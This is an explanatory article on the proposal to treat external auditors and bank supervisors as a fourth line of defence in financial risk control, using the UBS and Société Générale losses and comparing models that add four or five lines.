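# The "four lines of defence" proposal: external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line

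## The three lines of defence and the bodies outside the firm

The three lines of defence model divides the work of managing risk inside a company. The people who run the business form the first line and are responsible for the risks they take. Risk managers and compliance officers form the second line and monitor the first. Internal auditors, who are independent of both, form the third line and check whether the other two are doing their jobs. Banks and insurers use the model widely, and bank regulators include it in their guidance.

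External auditors and supervisors also look at a bank's risks, but from outside the bank. An external auditor is a firm that gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement. A supervisor is a public authority that licenses and examines individual banks or insurers and can order them to correct faults. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, proposed counting the two together as a fourth line. They published the proposal through the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, with a notice that the views were their own. The argument began with banks, but it is also relevant to companies that build advanced AI systems, which outside evaluators have started to test.

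### What each line does on a trading desk

In this example, a desk at a large bank trades mortgage-backed bonds and may hold no more than $100 million of a certain bond. The figures are invented, but the duties come mostly from the guidance of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the body of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards for banks. The bond rarely trades, so the trader has to estimate its value without a current market price. He has bought the full $100 million and still values it at what he paid. Other dealers would now pay only $92 million, so the desk is overstating the value of its holding by $8 million.

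The trader and the head of the desk are the first line. Under the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), business units take risks and remain accountable for managing them, so the head of the desk has the first responsibility for keeping the holding within its limit and making sure it is priced accurately. The first line checks most often. Arndorfer and Minto describe its controls as granular, working transaction by transaction, because the staff handle the process every day and know where it is weak. Software now does much of this checking, and can review every trade and pass only the exceptions to a manager. It would immediately flag an order for another $5 million of the bond for breaching the limit, but it might miss an out-of-date price. The trader is best placed to notice such a price, but also benefits from it because it makes the trader's results look better.

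The second line monitors the desk without trading. Its risk managers develop the limits, which the board approves, then measure the desk's exposure against them and challenge decisions that would add a material risk. Compliance officers check whether the desk follows the law and the bank's rules. Arndorfer and Minto also place the back office and the staff who validate the bank's models in the second line. For this bond, the second line's price verification team, which values the desk's holdings independently of the trader, should find the $8 million. Second-line checks run continuously (daily, for example) or at set intervals, and Arndorfer and Minto suggest looking more closely at units with high staff turnover or an unusual number of errors and corrections.

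The second line is only partly independent. The Basel Committee wants risk managers kept out of revenue generation, and wants the chief risk officer to report directly to the board or its risk committee. But the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, pointed out in *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) that these are still management functions. Second-line staff can step in and change the controls, so they cannot offer the board a truly independent analysis of them. For example, a price-verification team that wrote its own procedure is badly placed to tell the board that the procedure is poor.

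Internal audit is a unit inside the firm, independent of management, that checks the firm's controls and reports to the board. It provides assurance, which is an independent party's confirmation that controls or statements are what the firm claims they are. The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) calls for internal auditors to have full and unconditional access to the bank's records and the right to question any member of staff. It also bars them from designing or operating the controls they will later judge.

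The Committee's list of areas for internal audit to review includes both price verification and the controls against trading irregularities. In the case of the bond, an internal auditor would normally test some of the larger valuations rather than reprice everything the desk holds. The auditor would then ask where the price verifiers got their figures and what happened when those figures differed from the trader's.

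Internal audit checks the bank's activities far less often than the other two lines do. Its head assesses the bank's risks at least once a year and draws up a plan for the board to approve. Desks that look risky go near the top of the plan, and quieter ones may wait, since the annual plan can be part of a multi-year plan. Arndorfer and Minto accept that the third line can therefore provide periodic assessment but not continuous monitoring. Its effectiveness depends heavily on whether the auditors guess correctly where the problems are.

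Internal auditors cannot make the desk do anything either. Senior management has to act on their findings. If it does not, the head of internal audit tells the board or its audit committee, a group of independent or non-executive directors who oversee the accounts and the auditors. The board and senior management are not a line in the IIA's scheme, because the lines serve them.

### Where the model came from

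Turner (2022), a compliance consultant, writes in *Three lines of defence* that nobody really knows who invented the model. She traces the first reference to it by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, to a 2003 policy statement. In the passage she quotes, the FSA reported that a number of firms had already adopted the approach, with business managers as the first line, risk functions as the second and internal audit as the third, each reporting to different executives. The statement was probably *Building a framework for operational risk management*, which drew on practice at 22 UK financial firms, according to a trade press report from the time, *Op risk still at an early stage, says FSA*.

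The three lines model is older than 2013, the year in which Arndorfer and Minto say the IIA developed it. *Three lines of defence model comes under attack* recounts that the Basel Committee had already made the three lines a key part of its 2011 principles on operational risk, and the IIA notes under its diagram that it adapted the drawing from earlier European guidance. In January 2013 the IIA gave the model its standard wording (functions that own risks, functions that oversee them, functions that provide independent assurance) and recommended it to every organisation, whatever its size. It drew external auditors and regulators outside the three lines, but allowed that they could count as additional lines.

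The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) came out in July 2015, five months before Arndorfer and Minto's proposal. It set out the risk duties of business units, risk managers and internal auditors, and called them the three lines of defence. The principles are guidance, which national authorities apply as they see fit. The Committee has since consolidated its guidelines into one edition and opened a consultation on it in February 2026, as A&O Shearman noted in *BCBS consults on consolidated guidelines and sound practices for banks and supervisors* (2026). That edition defines the three lines in almost the same words as the 2015 principles.

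### The external auditor and the supervisor

A bank's audit committee chooses the external auditor or recommends one for the board or shareholders to approve, though in some countries shareholders appoint the auditor directly. The bank pays the fee, which is an obvious weakness in the arrangement. The Basel Committee's *External audit* (2026) tells audit committees that a cut in the fee should not lead to a narrower audit or a higher threshold for which errors are worth pursuing, unless there is a good reason.

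External auditors have a narrower task than internal auditors. They check whether the bank's financial statements are materially wrong, whether through fraud or error. They provide "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty, and "material" roughly means large enough to mislead someone who relies on the accounts. At a bank that earns $5 billion a year, an $8 million overvaluation on one desk may well be immaterial, but the problem could be material if the same method had also been used to value $20 billion of other bonds. In some countries external auditors also report on internal controls, but their main job is to audit the accounts.

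The auditor's opinion is chiefly for the shareholders. In many banking systems, a law or formal agreement also requires the auditor to report promptly to the supervisor anything of material significance to the supervisor's work. Under a safe harbour, an auditor who makes such a report in good faith does not breach client confidentiality. The auditor cannot order the bank to change anything, but it can refuse to give a clean opinion or resign. The effect of either step depends on how shareholders, lenders and the supervisor react. The Basel Committee expects the audit committee to investigate if the auditor resigns.

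A bank has no say in who supervises it. *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (Basel Committee, 2024), part of the minimum standard for supervisors worldwide, requires legislation to set out the authority's responsibilities and protect its independence. It also requires that the head of the authority serve a minimum term and lose the post early only on limited grounds, such as misconduct or incapacity. The principles are less specific about funding, which should not undermine the supervisor's autonomy. Some supervisors charge banks a levy, while others draw on central bank funds.

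The supervisor's main objective is the safety and soundness of banks and of the banking system. An examiner would therefore treat the $8 million as a sign of a wider problem. If nobody challenged this trader's price, perhaps nobody is challenging prices on other desks, in which case the bank may have less capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) than it reports. The supervisor has a right of access to the bank's board, staff and records, and it can raise the bank's capital requirement, order corrections, impose sanctions and, in extreme cases, revoke its licence.

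| | Internal auditor | External auditor | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The board approves the head of the unit | The audit committee, the board or the shareholders | The law gives it its role; the bank has no say |
| Who pays it | The bank, from a budget that the audit committee approves | The bank, through a fee that the audit committee reviews | Varies by country: often a levy on banks or central bank funds |
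| What it examines | Controls, risk management and governance across the whole bank | Whether the financial statements are free of material misstatement | The safety and soundness of the bank, including its controls and its internal audit |
| To whom it owes its duty | The board | Chiefly the shareholders; in many countries it must also alert the supervisor | The public, under the law that sets its objectives |
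| What it can compel | Access to records and staff, but no repairs | No changes at the bank; it can withhold a clean opinion or resign | Access, corrections and higher capital; it can impose sanctions and withdraw the licence |

In practice, internal auditors, external auditors and supervisors use one another's results. Supervisors assess a bank's internal audit unit to decide how far to use its findings, and in some countries they ask the external auditor to carry out extra assignments for them. The IIA observed in 2013 that external auditors and supervisors generally gather less extensive risk information than the three internal lines cover, because each outside body has a specific mission. Supervisors, who have the most power over a trading desk, therefore usually know less about its trades than the internal lines do.

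The Basel Committee defines a bank's internal control system as the rules and controls that govern the bank's organisation and operations, including its risk management, compliance and internal audit functions. This definition does not mention the external auditor or the supervisor. Arndorfer and Minto would make both "an inherent part of the internal control and risk monitoring systems", though they acknowledge that both remain outside the bank.

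Whether the external auditor and the supervisor are part of the firm's control system or a check on it affects who has to answer for a mistake, and how far a bank may count on them when it decides how many price verifiers to hire. Suppose the head of the desk, the price verifiers and the internal auditors all miss the $8 million, and a supervisor's examiner finds it. The control system worked, at the last attempt, if the examiner is part of it, but it failed if the examiner is an outsider who checks it.

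## The 2015 proposal to make auditors and supervisors a fourth line

In December 2015, Isabella Arndorfer of the Bank for International Settlements and Andrea Minto of Utrecht University proposed counting that examiner as part of the system. The bank's Financial Stability Institute published their paper as their own view, not as official policy.

Arndorfer and Minto object that the IIA designed the three lines for organisations of every kind, and so ignored what is peculiar to banks and insurers. Supervisors already involve themselves in a bank's organisation and strategy, partly because one bank's failure can bring down others. Arndorfer and Minto think a model of a bank's controls should give these outsiders a definite role.

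### Four weaknesses in the three lines

Arndorfer and Minto find one weakness in the first line, two in the second and one in the third. They draw their examples from two banks. UBS, the largest Swiss bank, lost tens of billions of dollars on US mortgages in 2007 and 2008. Société Générale, a French bank, lost €4.9 billion in January 2008 because of a single trader, Jérôme Kerviel.

The first line is weak because banks have mostly rewarded traders for revenue, even though traders are supposed to control the risks they take. Arndorfer and Minto ask how a bank should pay a trader who meets every control target but earns the bank nothing. They tentatively suggest keeping bonuses small and paying them only to traders who have met a control target. They cite UBS as an example of what can go wrong. Its mortgage positions outgrew its controls, and top management received only a watered-down account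 of the exposure.

UBS accepted part of this criticism. It told shareholders that its pay structure gave "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term", as Lanka Business Online reported. But the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which supervised UBS, found no evidence in *Subprime Crisis* (2008) that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to get a higher bonus. They had believed the positions were safe. The commission also described a different incentive, created by UBS's funding policy. The bank funded all its businesses on the same favourable terms, whatever they bought, so a desk could make money by holding enormous amounts of a bond that yielded very little. A stricter bonus rule for traders would not have changed that policy.

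The first problem in the second line is the independence of risk managers. Most formally report to the board but deal with senior management day to day, and over time they may adopt the outlook of the traders they monitor. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission saw a similar problem at UBS, where traders pressed the risk controllers for quick, favourable decisions and the controllers tended to do their checks and valuations as quickly and sparingly as they could.

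The second line may also lack skill. A risk manager can be fully independent and still not know enough to challenge a complex model or value a bond that hardly trades. People who know enough can usually earn more in the first line. Arndorfer and Minto give the example of Kerviel, who kept unauthorised positions for more than a year. Back-office and risk staff asked him about irregularities several times, but never challenged his false answers forcefully enough.

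Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's inspectors, gives a fuller account. Kerviel bet on stock index futures, contracts that gain or lose value as the index moves. He hid the bets by entering fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. He often gave these trades a start date far in the future, because nobody would try to confirm them until shortly before that date. He deleted them before then. The inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades of this type, along with seven forged emails. In January 2008 he built a €49 billion bet on rising markets. The bank lost €6.4 billion when it closed the bet, and his hidden profit of €1.5 billion from 2007 reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

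The inspectors found that control staff had nearly always followed their procedures. But staff did not systematically look further than the procedures required, and they did not think to report large anomalies to their superiors unless a procedure required it. The bank had no controls on cancelled trades or trades with a deferred start date, and the inspectors thought such controls would probably have exposed the fraud. The accounting firm PwC, which also reviewed the case, found that the bank had given its control functions too few resources for the amount of trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. More expert staff might have asked Kerviel harder questions, but a simple rule to review cancelled trades might have caught him sooner.

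The weakness in the third line is the risk assessment behind the audit plan. Arndorfer and Minto doubt that all internal auditors have had enough exposure to risk-taking to judge well. Their example of UBS does not quite fit, because the bank's internal auditors did pick the right desk, the one that traded US mortgage-backed derivatives, and found weaknesses in its controls. But they were too slow, taking months to validate and finalise their report.

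Both cases also date from 2007 and 2008, before the IIA gave the model its standard wording and before banks rebuilt their risk functions after the financial crisis. The cases show that business units, risk managers and internal auditors can all fail together, but are weak evidence about how the three lines worked in 2015. Arndorfer and Minto mention later scandals, such as the manipulation of the Libor interest rate, but do not trace how each line failed in them.

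### The information that a bank lacks

A bank could try to repair all four weaknesses by itself. It could change how it pays traders, give risk managers more independence, recruit better ones and train its auditors. Arndorfer and Minto accept that such an "enlightened" version of the three lines would help. Their central argument is that the bank's controllers would still lack some of the material information they need to measure and limit its risks.

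Their description of the outside bodies suggests what some of the missing facts might be, though they do not list them. An external auditor works for other firms in the same industry and can see how those firms deal with the same problem. A supervisor examines many banks. In the trading desk example, the price verifiers may have little evidence to counter a trader who insists that his bond is worth $100 million. A supervisor who has just visited three other banks might know that all three value the same holding at about $92 million.

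The bank, in turn, knows things relevant to its risk that its supervisor does not. Supervisors often lack the staff and money to review a bank's controls themselves, and Arndorfer and Minto think the growing complexity of banking has made this information gap harder to close.

The Libor scandal illustrates the argument better than UBS does. Soon afterwards, the same authors' *Why is “four” better than “three” when it comes to the lines*, on the RENFORCE Blog, restated the proposal and opened with the scandal, which it said involved 20 banks in ten countries. Even excellent internal auditors at one of those banks would have seen only that bank's part in it.

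Société Générale also had a warning from outside, which Arndorfer and Minto do not mention. In November 2007 Eurex, a derivatives exchange, sent the bank two letters about Kerviel's trading. One question concerned the purchase of 6,000 futures on Germany's DAX index within two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. Eurex could see his real trades without the fictitious ones that disguised them inside the bank. But the bank's inspectors found that it had replied with Kerviel's own explanations, which did not answer all the questions, and that his manager had failed to react. The bank offered Eurex a conference call, but Eurex did not respond. An exchange is neither an external auditor nor a supervisor, so it would not belong to the fourth line. Still, the episode supports the idea that outsiders can hold information that a bank's controllers need, although it also shows that such information is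 of little use if the bank simply asks the trader to explain it.

Arndorfer and Minto's own support for the central argument is weaker. They reason that if the three lines were enough, nobody would be calling so urgently for more dialogue between supervisors and banks. But people could call for more dialogue after a crisis for many reasons, and the calls do not prove that any particular bank lacked information.

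One objection is that UBS and Société Générale already had external auditors and supervisors in 2007, so calling them a fourth line would not have added anyone. Arndorfer and Minto can answer that these bodies were not working together. They point to British findings that the lack of dialogue between auditors and supervisors before the crisis was a significant weakness. The information the parties would have to share therefore matters more in their proposal than the new line on the diagram.

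### What the three parties would exchange

Arndorfer and Minto draw internal audit, the external auditor and the supervisor as the corners of a triangle, with information passing both ways along each side.

| | What it gives | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Detailed findings on controls and risky areas; where the law allows, direct help with the external audit | The supervisor's view of the bank's risks; the external auditor's report and its experience of other firms |
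| External auditor | What the audit has revealed about the bank's risks and controls, including serious problems that the supervisor should know about | Early notice of what worries the supervisor; supervisory findings that may affect the accounts; internal audit's reports |
| Supervisor | Its own information on the bank's risks and on ways to reduce them | Evidence that it could not easily collect itself, early enough to act before a problem becomes serious |

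Suppose the supervisor tells the external auditor before the audit that it is worried about the prices of rarely traded bonds. The auditor can then question management about individual bonds it might otherwise have passed over. If the auditor finds that the bank has no reliable way to price them, it tells the supervisor, which may not have had the staff to find this out. Internal audit can also show the external auditor which desks have had pricing problems before.

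The parties would not merge. Each would keep its own legal duties, and the external auditor would have to check whatever it took from internal audit. Arndorfer and Minto want rules to require the following:

- regular exchanges before and during an audit, on agreed terms, with extra meetings when something comes up;
- feedback afterwards on how useful the exchanges were, and regular checks on each party's independence;
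- a power for supervisors to request any information that internal or external auditors hold;
- an audit scope that all three parties set together;
- shared audit methods, and joint discussion of the most important plans for fixing faults.

Arndorfer and Minto also insist that internal auditors get the same safe harbour that external auditors have in some countries. An internal auditor who expects a lawsuit will keep quiet, and they concede that their case for a fourth line would then fail. Further rules would have to set out who may see which information, since information about one bank could otherwise reach another bank's internal auditors. They would also adapt the arrangements to each bank's size and activities, so a small savings bank would not need the same meetings as UBS.

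The joint audit scope is probably the most demanding item on the list. In the bond example, the three parties would meet before the audit and decide whether to test the desk's prices. If they decided not to and the $8 million error went unnoticed, the supervisor could hardly blame the internal auditors, because it had helped make that decision.

### The supervisor as assessor and collaborator

Internal auditors have good reason to be careful around supervisors, because supervisors judge their work. Arndorfer and Minto call this a vertical relationship and want to add a horizontal one, in which the supervisor treats internal audit as an equal and shares information in return for what it receives. Their argument relies on psychological research which found that people disclose more to those they trust and who confide in them. They would even have supervisors receive as much information as if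 they belonged to the bank's internal structure.

In the vertical relationship, for example, an examiner might read internal audit's file on the trading desk and conclude that the auditors tested too few bonds. In the horizontal one, another official might tell the head of internal audit that several banks are struggling to price this kind of bond, and ask what she has seen. She might mention a half-finished audit with worrying results, which she would be less likely to show to the examiner who assesses her.

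Arndorfer and Minto suggest that the supervisor give the two roles to different teams or individuals. This seems sensible, but they do not say what the two teams may tell each other. If the collaborators pass everything on to the assessors, the head of internal audit will soon become guarded with both teams. If they pass on nothing, the assessors may tell the bank that all is well while the collaborators have evidence of a dangerous fault. A workable rule would have to fall somewhere in between, perhaps letting the collaborators tell the assessors about a danger to the bank but not about a clumsy piece of audit work.

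### UBS with three lines and with four

Most of UBS's trouble came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of debts, in this case mostly bonds backed by US mortgages, that a bank divides into slices. Losses hit the lowest slices first and the "super senior" slice at the top last. Rating agencies gave the super senior slices their highest grade, AAA. UBS assembled CDOs and sold many of the slices, but kept the super senior ones because they yielded too little to attract buyers. By the start of the crisis it held about $50 billion of them. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, they cost UBS about $21.7 billion, roughly half of its $42.8 billion in write-downs up to mid-2008.

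The first and second lines both thought these slices were almost free of risk. UBS's risk models gave so much weight to the AAA rating that important internal reports omitted the slices. Senior management also saw only the positions that remained after hedging, even when a hedge was very thin. Suppose a desk held $1 billion of super senior slices and bought protection against the first 4% of losses. The protection would cover $40 million, but senior management's figures would leave out the whole $1 billion.

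According to Arndorfer and Minto, internal audit, the third line, found the weaknesses in the desk's controls but reported them too late. According to the supervisor, however, internal audit repeatedly criticised the investment bank's computer systems and its procedures for approving new business, but in its many reviews there it never warned of the risks of subprime mortgage securities (those backed by loans to weaker borrowers).

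The auditors came closest when they pointed out at a risk committee meeting that an AAA-rated CDO slice could lose value much more suddenly than other AAA bonds. The committee was looking into losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house investment business that UBS closed in May 2007, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. The commission found no sign that anyone followed up on the auditors' point. The risk committee did order a "Deep Dive" into whether the investment bank was running similar risks, but the results came only after the crisis began. UBS did not understand its exposure until August 2007.

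The following illustration of what a fourth line might have changed is guesswork, and the audit dates, the meetings and everything the outsiders do are invented. Suppose the internal auditors finish their tests in March 2007 and issue their final report in July. With three lines, the board waits until July for the findings, but a fourth line lets the head of internal audit share her draft in April, at a regular meeting with the supervisor's collaborating team. She reports that the systems cannot keep up with the volume of business, that the bank approves CDO deals one by one at a late stage, and that nobody has capped the total. The supervisor asks how much the desk holds before hedging, and learns a week later that the figure is in the tens of billions. In May the external auditor, who now knows about this too, asks how the desk values slices that hardly anyone wants to buy.

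The supervisor could then have compared UBS with its competitors, some of which had begun to reduce their exposure to US housing in the third quarter of 2006. If it had demanded a cap in May, it would have acted about three months before UBS recognised the problem. The desk was still adding to its holdings in the second quarter of 2007, so a cap would have prevented some of the losses, but it would not have removed the slices UBS already owned.

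This scenario is optimistic because it assumes the supervisor would have asked the right question. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission conceded that the relevant authorities, like almost everyone else in the market, had failed to recognise the risks in time. If it had seen the draft findings in April, it might just as easily have discussed computer systems at length. A quicker audit report would not have solved this either, since internal audit's reviews contained no warning about subprime mortgages.

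UBS also already had much of the relevant information. Its own research analysts published evidence that the subprime market was getting worse, and gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", though even they did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer. So the case does not fully support the claim that a bank's controllers lack information. No one had put the facts together, a problem Arndorfer and Minto partly allow for when they name the lack of a comprehensive overview as the model's "Achilles heel". An outsider might have supplied that overview, but would have had to interpret the facts better than the supervisors of the time did.

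This history warrants some caution because the commission based its investigation partly on UBS's own inquiry. UBS's top lawyer and its internal auditors prepared the report on that inquiry, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, so internal audit helped to write the account of its own performance. The commission was also investigating a bank that it had been responsible for supervising.

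### Which weaknesses a fourth line would reach

A fourth line would help internal audit most. A supervisor that has seen trouble at other banks can tell the auditors where to look, and regular meetings would let auditors share serious findings before the final report. But three parties who plan an audit together may also miss the same risks. If internal auditors, external auditors and supervisors had met to discuss UBS in early 2007, all three would probably have trusted AAA ratings.

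The proposal could also make up for some of the second line's lack of skill. The external auditor can bring in valuation specialists, and the supervisor can compare one bank's models with another's. But they would do this only occasionally, while the price verifiers have to value the bonds every day. Arndorfer and Minto also acknowledge that inspectors have frequently found faults in external auditors' own work on valuations.

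The second line's independence is harder to protect from outside because the triangle does not include risk managers. If they give in to the traders, internal audit has to notice and tell the supervisor, which then has to press the board to protect them. This could work, but it is an indirect way to help risk managers who have to keep working with the head of the trading desk.

The proposal would leave pay largely unchanged, because better communication between auditors and supervisors does not alter what a trader earns for taking a risk. A supervisor with powers over pay can use them without becoming a line of defence. Arndorfer and Minto themselves suggest tying bonuses to a control target, which a bank can do without outside help. Yet they also report that many experts consider the first line the most important control.

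### The risks that Arndorfer and Minto saw

The paper identifies two risks. A supervisor with a role in the bank's control system could lose its independence and objectivity, and closer contact could tempt it to influence the bank's strategy, which a private company should decide for itself.

The cap in the UBS illustration shows how hard it can be to draw that line. UBS had repeatedly discussed limits on the size of its balance sheet and rejected them. Even after the losses, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission called that decision a legitimate business judgement. Yet it also found that UBS had broken banking law by neither properly assessing nor limiting the risks of its CDOs. A supervisor that demanded a cap in May 2007 could therefore have been seen either as enforcing the law or as running the bank's business for it.

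Another worry is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else is expected to catch or bear the consequences. Arndorfer and Minto warn that badly designed disclosure rules could make it worse, but they cite only anecdotal evidence and do not explain in detail how this would happen. One plausible mechanism is overconfidence in controls. The people who built up UBS's CDO positions relied on the supposed strength of the bank's risk controls, and the commission listed overconfidence in those controls among the bank's main failures. A trader who already trusts three lines to catch his mistakes could become even more careless if he hears that there is a fourth.

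"The 'four lines of defence model' for financial institutions" also argues that more information is not always better. It compares the problem with a government's decision about how much to reveal about banks' assets during a financial crisis. At UBS, the risk systems produced a great deal of information but no early warning about subprime mortgages. If internal audit sends the supervisor hundreds of reports a year, the supervisor may pay no more attention to the important one than the bank did.

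Arndorfer and Minto had little research to help them weigh these dangers against the benefits. They found no study that directly examined a four-line model, and described research on how the three parties' interaction affects corporate governance as "sparse, if not absent". They also gave no example of a bank that had tried the full arrangement. On the RENFORCE Blog, they reported that the IIA had taken great interest in the model and was going to comment on how to apply it.

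## Other models that add a fourth or fifth line

Other writers had added lines to the model before Arndorfer and Minto did, but they disagreed about who should be in them. Depending on the author, the fourth line can be a bank's executives, its board, its internal auditors, its external auditor, or the external auditor together with the supervisor. A report that "the fourth line" missed the $8 million overvaluation on the trading desk could therefore be blaming any of them.

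Some authors add lines inside the firm, usually the executives and the board, because they think the worst failures start at the top. Others add outsiders, because a firm's own employees can never be fully independent of it.

### Executives and the board as extra lines

Sean Lyons, who writes about what he calls corporate defence, published a paper on "stakeholder lines of defense" in 2011 with the Conference Board, a business research group. *Response to Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Consultation* (Lyons, 2015), his letter to the Committee's consultation on governance principles for banks, lists five lines. The first is line managers, the second is risk, compliance and control functions, and the third is internal audit together with the board's audit and risk committees. Executive management is the fourth line and the board is the fifth. Lyons calls these internal lines and mentions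 that others exist outside the organisation, but he does not number the external ones.

Lyons wants to fix weak oversight by boards and executives, which is named as a contributing factor in many accounts of the 2008 financial crisis. He thinks each line should monitor and report on the others, so that a higher line can step in when a lower one fails. The Basel Committee did not adopt his suggestion and kept three lines in the principles it published six months later. Lyons's five lines reappear in his later book on corporate defence, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *Book review*.

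The third and fifth lines overlap in his scheme, because members of the audit committee, which is part of the third line, also sit on the board, which is the fifth. If they misread an internal audit report on the trading desk, they are also among the directors who are supposed to catch the mistake.

*Management and Board as Lines of Defense* (Reynolds, 2023), an article for the consultancy Treliant, also makes executive management the fourth line and the board the fifth. Peter Reynolds has worked as a regulator and as a bank's chief risk officer. His main example is Silicon Valley Bank, the US bank that failed in March 2023. The bank had no chief risk officer for eight months while it was growing and launching new products. An interim office did the job, but its members lacked the skills, and having a member from management compromised its independence. Reynolds blames the board for letting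 this continue.

He also recalls a chief executive who, to save money, decided alone to send private clients' information to a contractor in a country on a watch list. The bank eventually reversed the decision. A compliance officer would have found it hard to overrule the chief executive, but a board could have.

Reynolds's article also contains some evidence against adding lines. After 2008, some banks created separate controls groups, which often duplicated the work of the operational risk staff. Others tried a "1.5 line" between the business and the risk managers, which left people unsure who was responsible for what. The two lines he proposes would not create new departments, since every bank already has executives and a board, but they could still make it unclear who has to act.

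In *More on the Five Lines of Defense* (2014), James DeLoach of Protiviti, another consultancy, makes the firm's culture, or "tone of the organization", the first line. This moves the business units to second, risk and compliance to third and internal audit to fourth. Executive management, overseen by the board, is the fifth. He says he and Lyons developed their models independently.

DeLoach believes that a flawed tone lies behind almost every serious breakdown in risk management, from Enron to the Challenger disaster. This is difficult to test because people looking back at a disaster can nearly always find something wrong with the culture. Tone is also an odd thing to call a line, because it isn't a person or group that can be asked to explain a mistake. DeLoach makes executives and unit managers responsible for it, but they already belong to other lines.

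In The Conference Board's *Rethinking the Traditional “Three Lines of Defense” Risk Management Model* (2019), the risk consultant Tim Leech proposed replacing the three lines of defence with five "lines of assurance": work units, specialist units, internal audit, the chief executive with other top executives, and the board. He was responding to a draft revision of the IIA's model. He thought the draft had in effect made the board a fourth line, but complained that it still left out the chief executive, whose role he considered essential.

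Leech's more interesting complaint is that the draft assumed business managers, the first line, would not assess their own risks and report them upwards. He compared this to factories that once relied on an inspection department to find defects after production. To meet his objection, a bank with any number of lines could require the head of the trading desk to tell the chief executive and the board how uncertain the bond's price is, rather than wait for someone else to discover it.

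### Outsiders as extra lines

ACCA's *Four lines of defence and assurance mapping*, written for candidates in the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants' professional exams, uses a simpler version in which the external auditor alone is the fourth line. Internal auditors are employees, so internal politics may influence them, and management may keep them out of certain areas. An external auditor is more independent but sees the business only once a year. This version leaves out the supervisor, which is reasonable for a general course because some businesses, such as furniture makers, have no equivalent of a bank supervisor.

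The students use the four lines to draw an assurance map, which lists each important risk and what each line does about it. In ACCA's example, the risk is that someone gains unauthorised access to the company's computers. Without controls, the likelihood and impact are both high. The first line has firewalls and passwords, and in the second line IT specialists review failed logins. Together they reduce the likelihood to low, though the impact stays moderate to high. Internal auditors then try to get in with unauthorised passwords. The map shows that the last line adds little against this risk, because the external auditor only reports weaknesses it spots while auditing the accounts.

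The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) uses nearly the same scheme, but its fourth line also includes other independent assurers from outside the firm. ICAEW's *The Four Lines of Defence* (2018) rates the objectivity of the first line as low, the second as moderate and the last two as strong, but gives no data for these ratings. It advises firms to put more of their controls in the earlier lines, where staff notice mistakes sooner and can correct them more easily. It also says that the quality of the assurance matters more than which line a firm assigns it to.

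In *Beyond the three lines of defense*, Georgios Vousinas (2021) proposes a model designed specifically for regulated financial institutions. It keeps the usual three lines and adds external audit as the fourth and the supervisor as the fifth. Like Arndorfer and Minto, he argues that the three lines need updating to suit these institutions better. Arndorfer and Minto add the same two outsiders but place them together in a single fourth line.

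| Model | First line | Second line | Third line | Fourth line | Fifth line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA (2013) | Business managers | Risk and compliance functions | Internal audit | None | None |
| Arndorfer and Minto | Business managers | Risk and compliance functions | Internal audit | External auditor and supervisor | None |
| Lyons | Line managers | Risk, compliance and control functions | Internal audit, audit committee and risk committee | Executive management | Board |
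| Reynolds | Business units | Independent risk management | Internal audit | Executive management | Board |
| DeLoach | Tone of the organisation | Business unit managers | Risk and compliance functions | Internal audit | Executive management, overseen by the board |
| Vousinas | Business managers | Risk and compliance functions | Internal audit | External auditor | Supervisor |
| ACCA | Staff and managers who operate daily controls | Management and specialist reviews; board oversight | Internal audit | External auditor | None |
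| ICAEW | Management policies and controls | Risk, compliance and board reviews | Internal audit | External auditor and other outside assurers | None |

A model with more lines does not necessarily include more people. Lyons puts the board in the fifth line, but ACCA puts it in the second. DeLoach notes that ISACA, an association for information technology auditors and risk professionals, once put the board in the third line beside internal audit. ISACA's *The Three Lines of Defence Related to Risk Governance* (2011) also puts external auditors in the third line.

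### Whether the auditor and the supervisor should share a line

Suppose the trader values the bond correctly but holds $130 million of it, above the limit of $100 million. The external auditor may have no reason to object, because the accounts are accurate. The supervisor would want to know why nobody enforced the limit. A bank that groups the auditor and the supervisor in a single fourth line might conclude that this line covers trading limits, when only the supervisor is likely to look at them.

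A bank that wants less scrutiny can also press for a cheaper audit or look for a more lenient auditor, but it cannot replace its supervisor. A separate line for the supervisor shows that another body can still order a correction if the auditor gives in.

Grouping external auditors and supervisors together can also make the supervisor's job sound like the auditor's. The Tribune's *Third line corporate defence*, a newspaper column, counts external auditors, regulators and other outside bodies as one fourth line, and says this line provides assurance to shareholders, the board and senior management. That describes an external auditor fairly well, but a supervisor works for the public, and a board is mistaken if it treats a quiet year with its supervisor as proof that the organisation is sound.

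Vousinas's separation therefore seems the better choice for a bank that is deciding who checks what. One drawback is that his numbering suggests the supervisor comes after the auditor, although an examiner may well visit the trading desk months before the audit begins. Giving the auditor and supervisor separate numbers would not harm the exchange of information that Arndorfer and Minto want, since their own triangle already puts the two at different corners. Under either scheme, whether the auditor tells the supervisor about the bond depends on the law and on their meetings.

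### What a board can repair

An extra line can help by finding problems that the other lines missed, or by making someone act on problems they have already found. Boards are much better placed to do the second.

Suppose, for example, that each of the three lines misses one serious problem in five, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Together they would miss 8 problems in every 1,000. An extra line with its own information and the same error rate would reduce that to fewer than 2, but a board that knows only what the three lines report would still miss all 8. Real mistakes are often related, as when everyone at UBS trusted the same AAA ratings, so even a well-informed outsider would usually help less than this. A board can question staff directly, as Reynolds recommends, but its members have little time to check bond prices.

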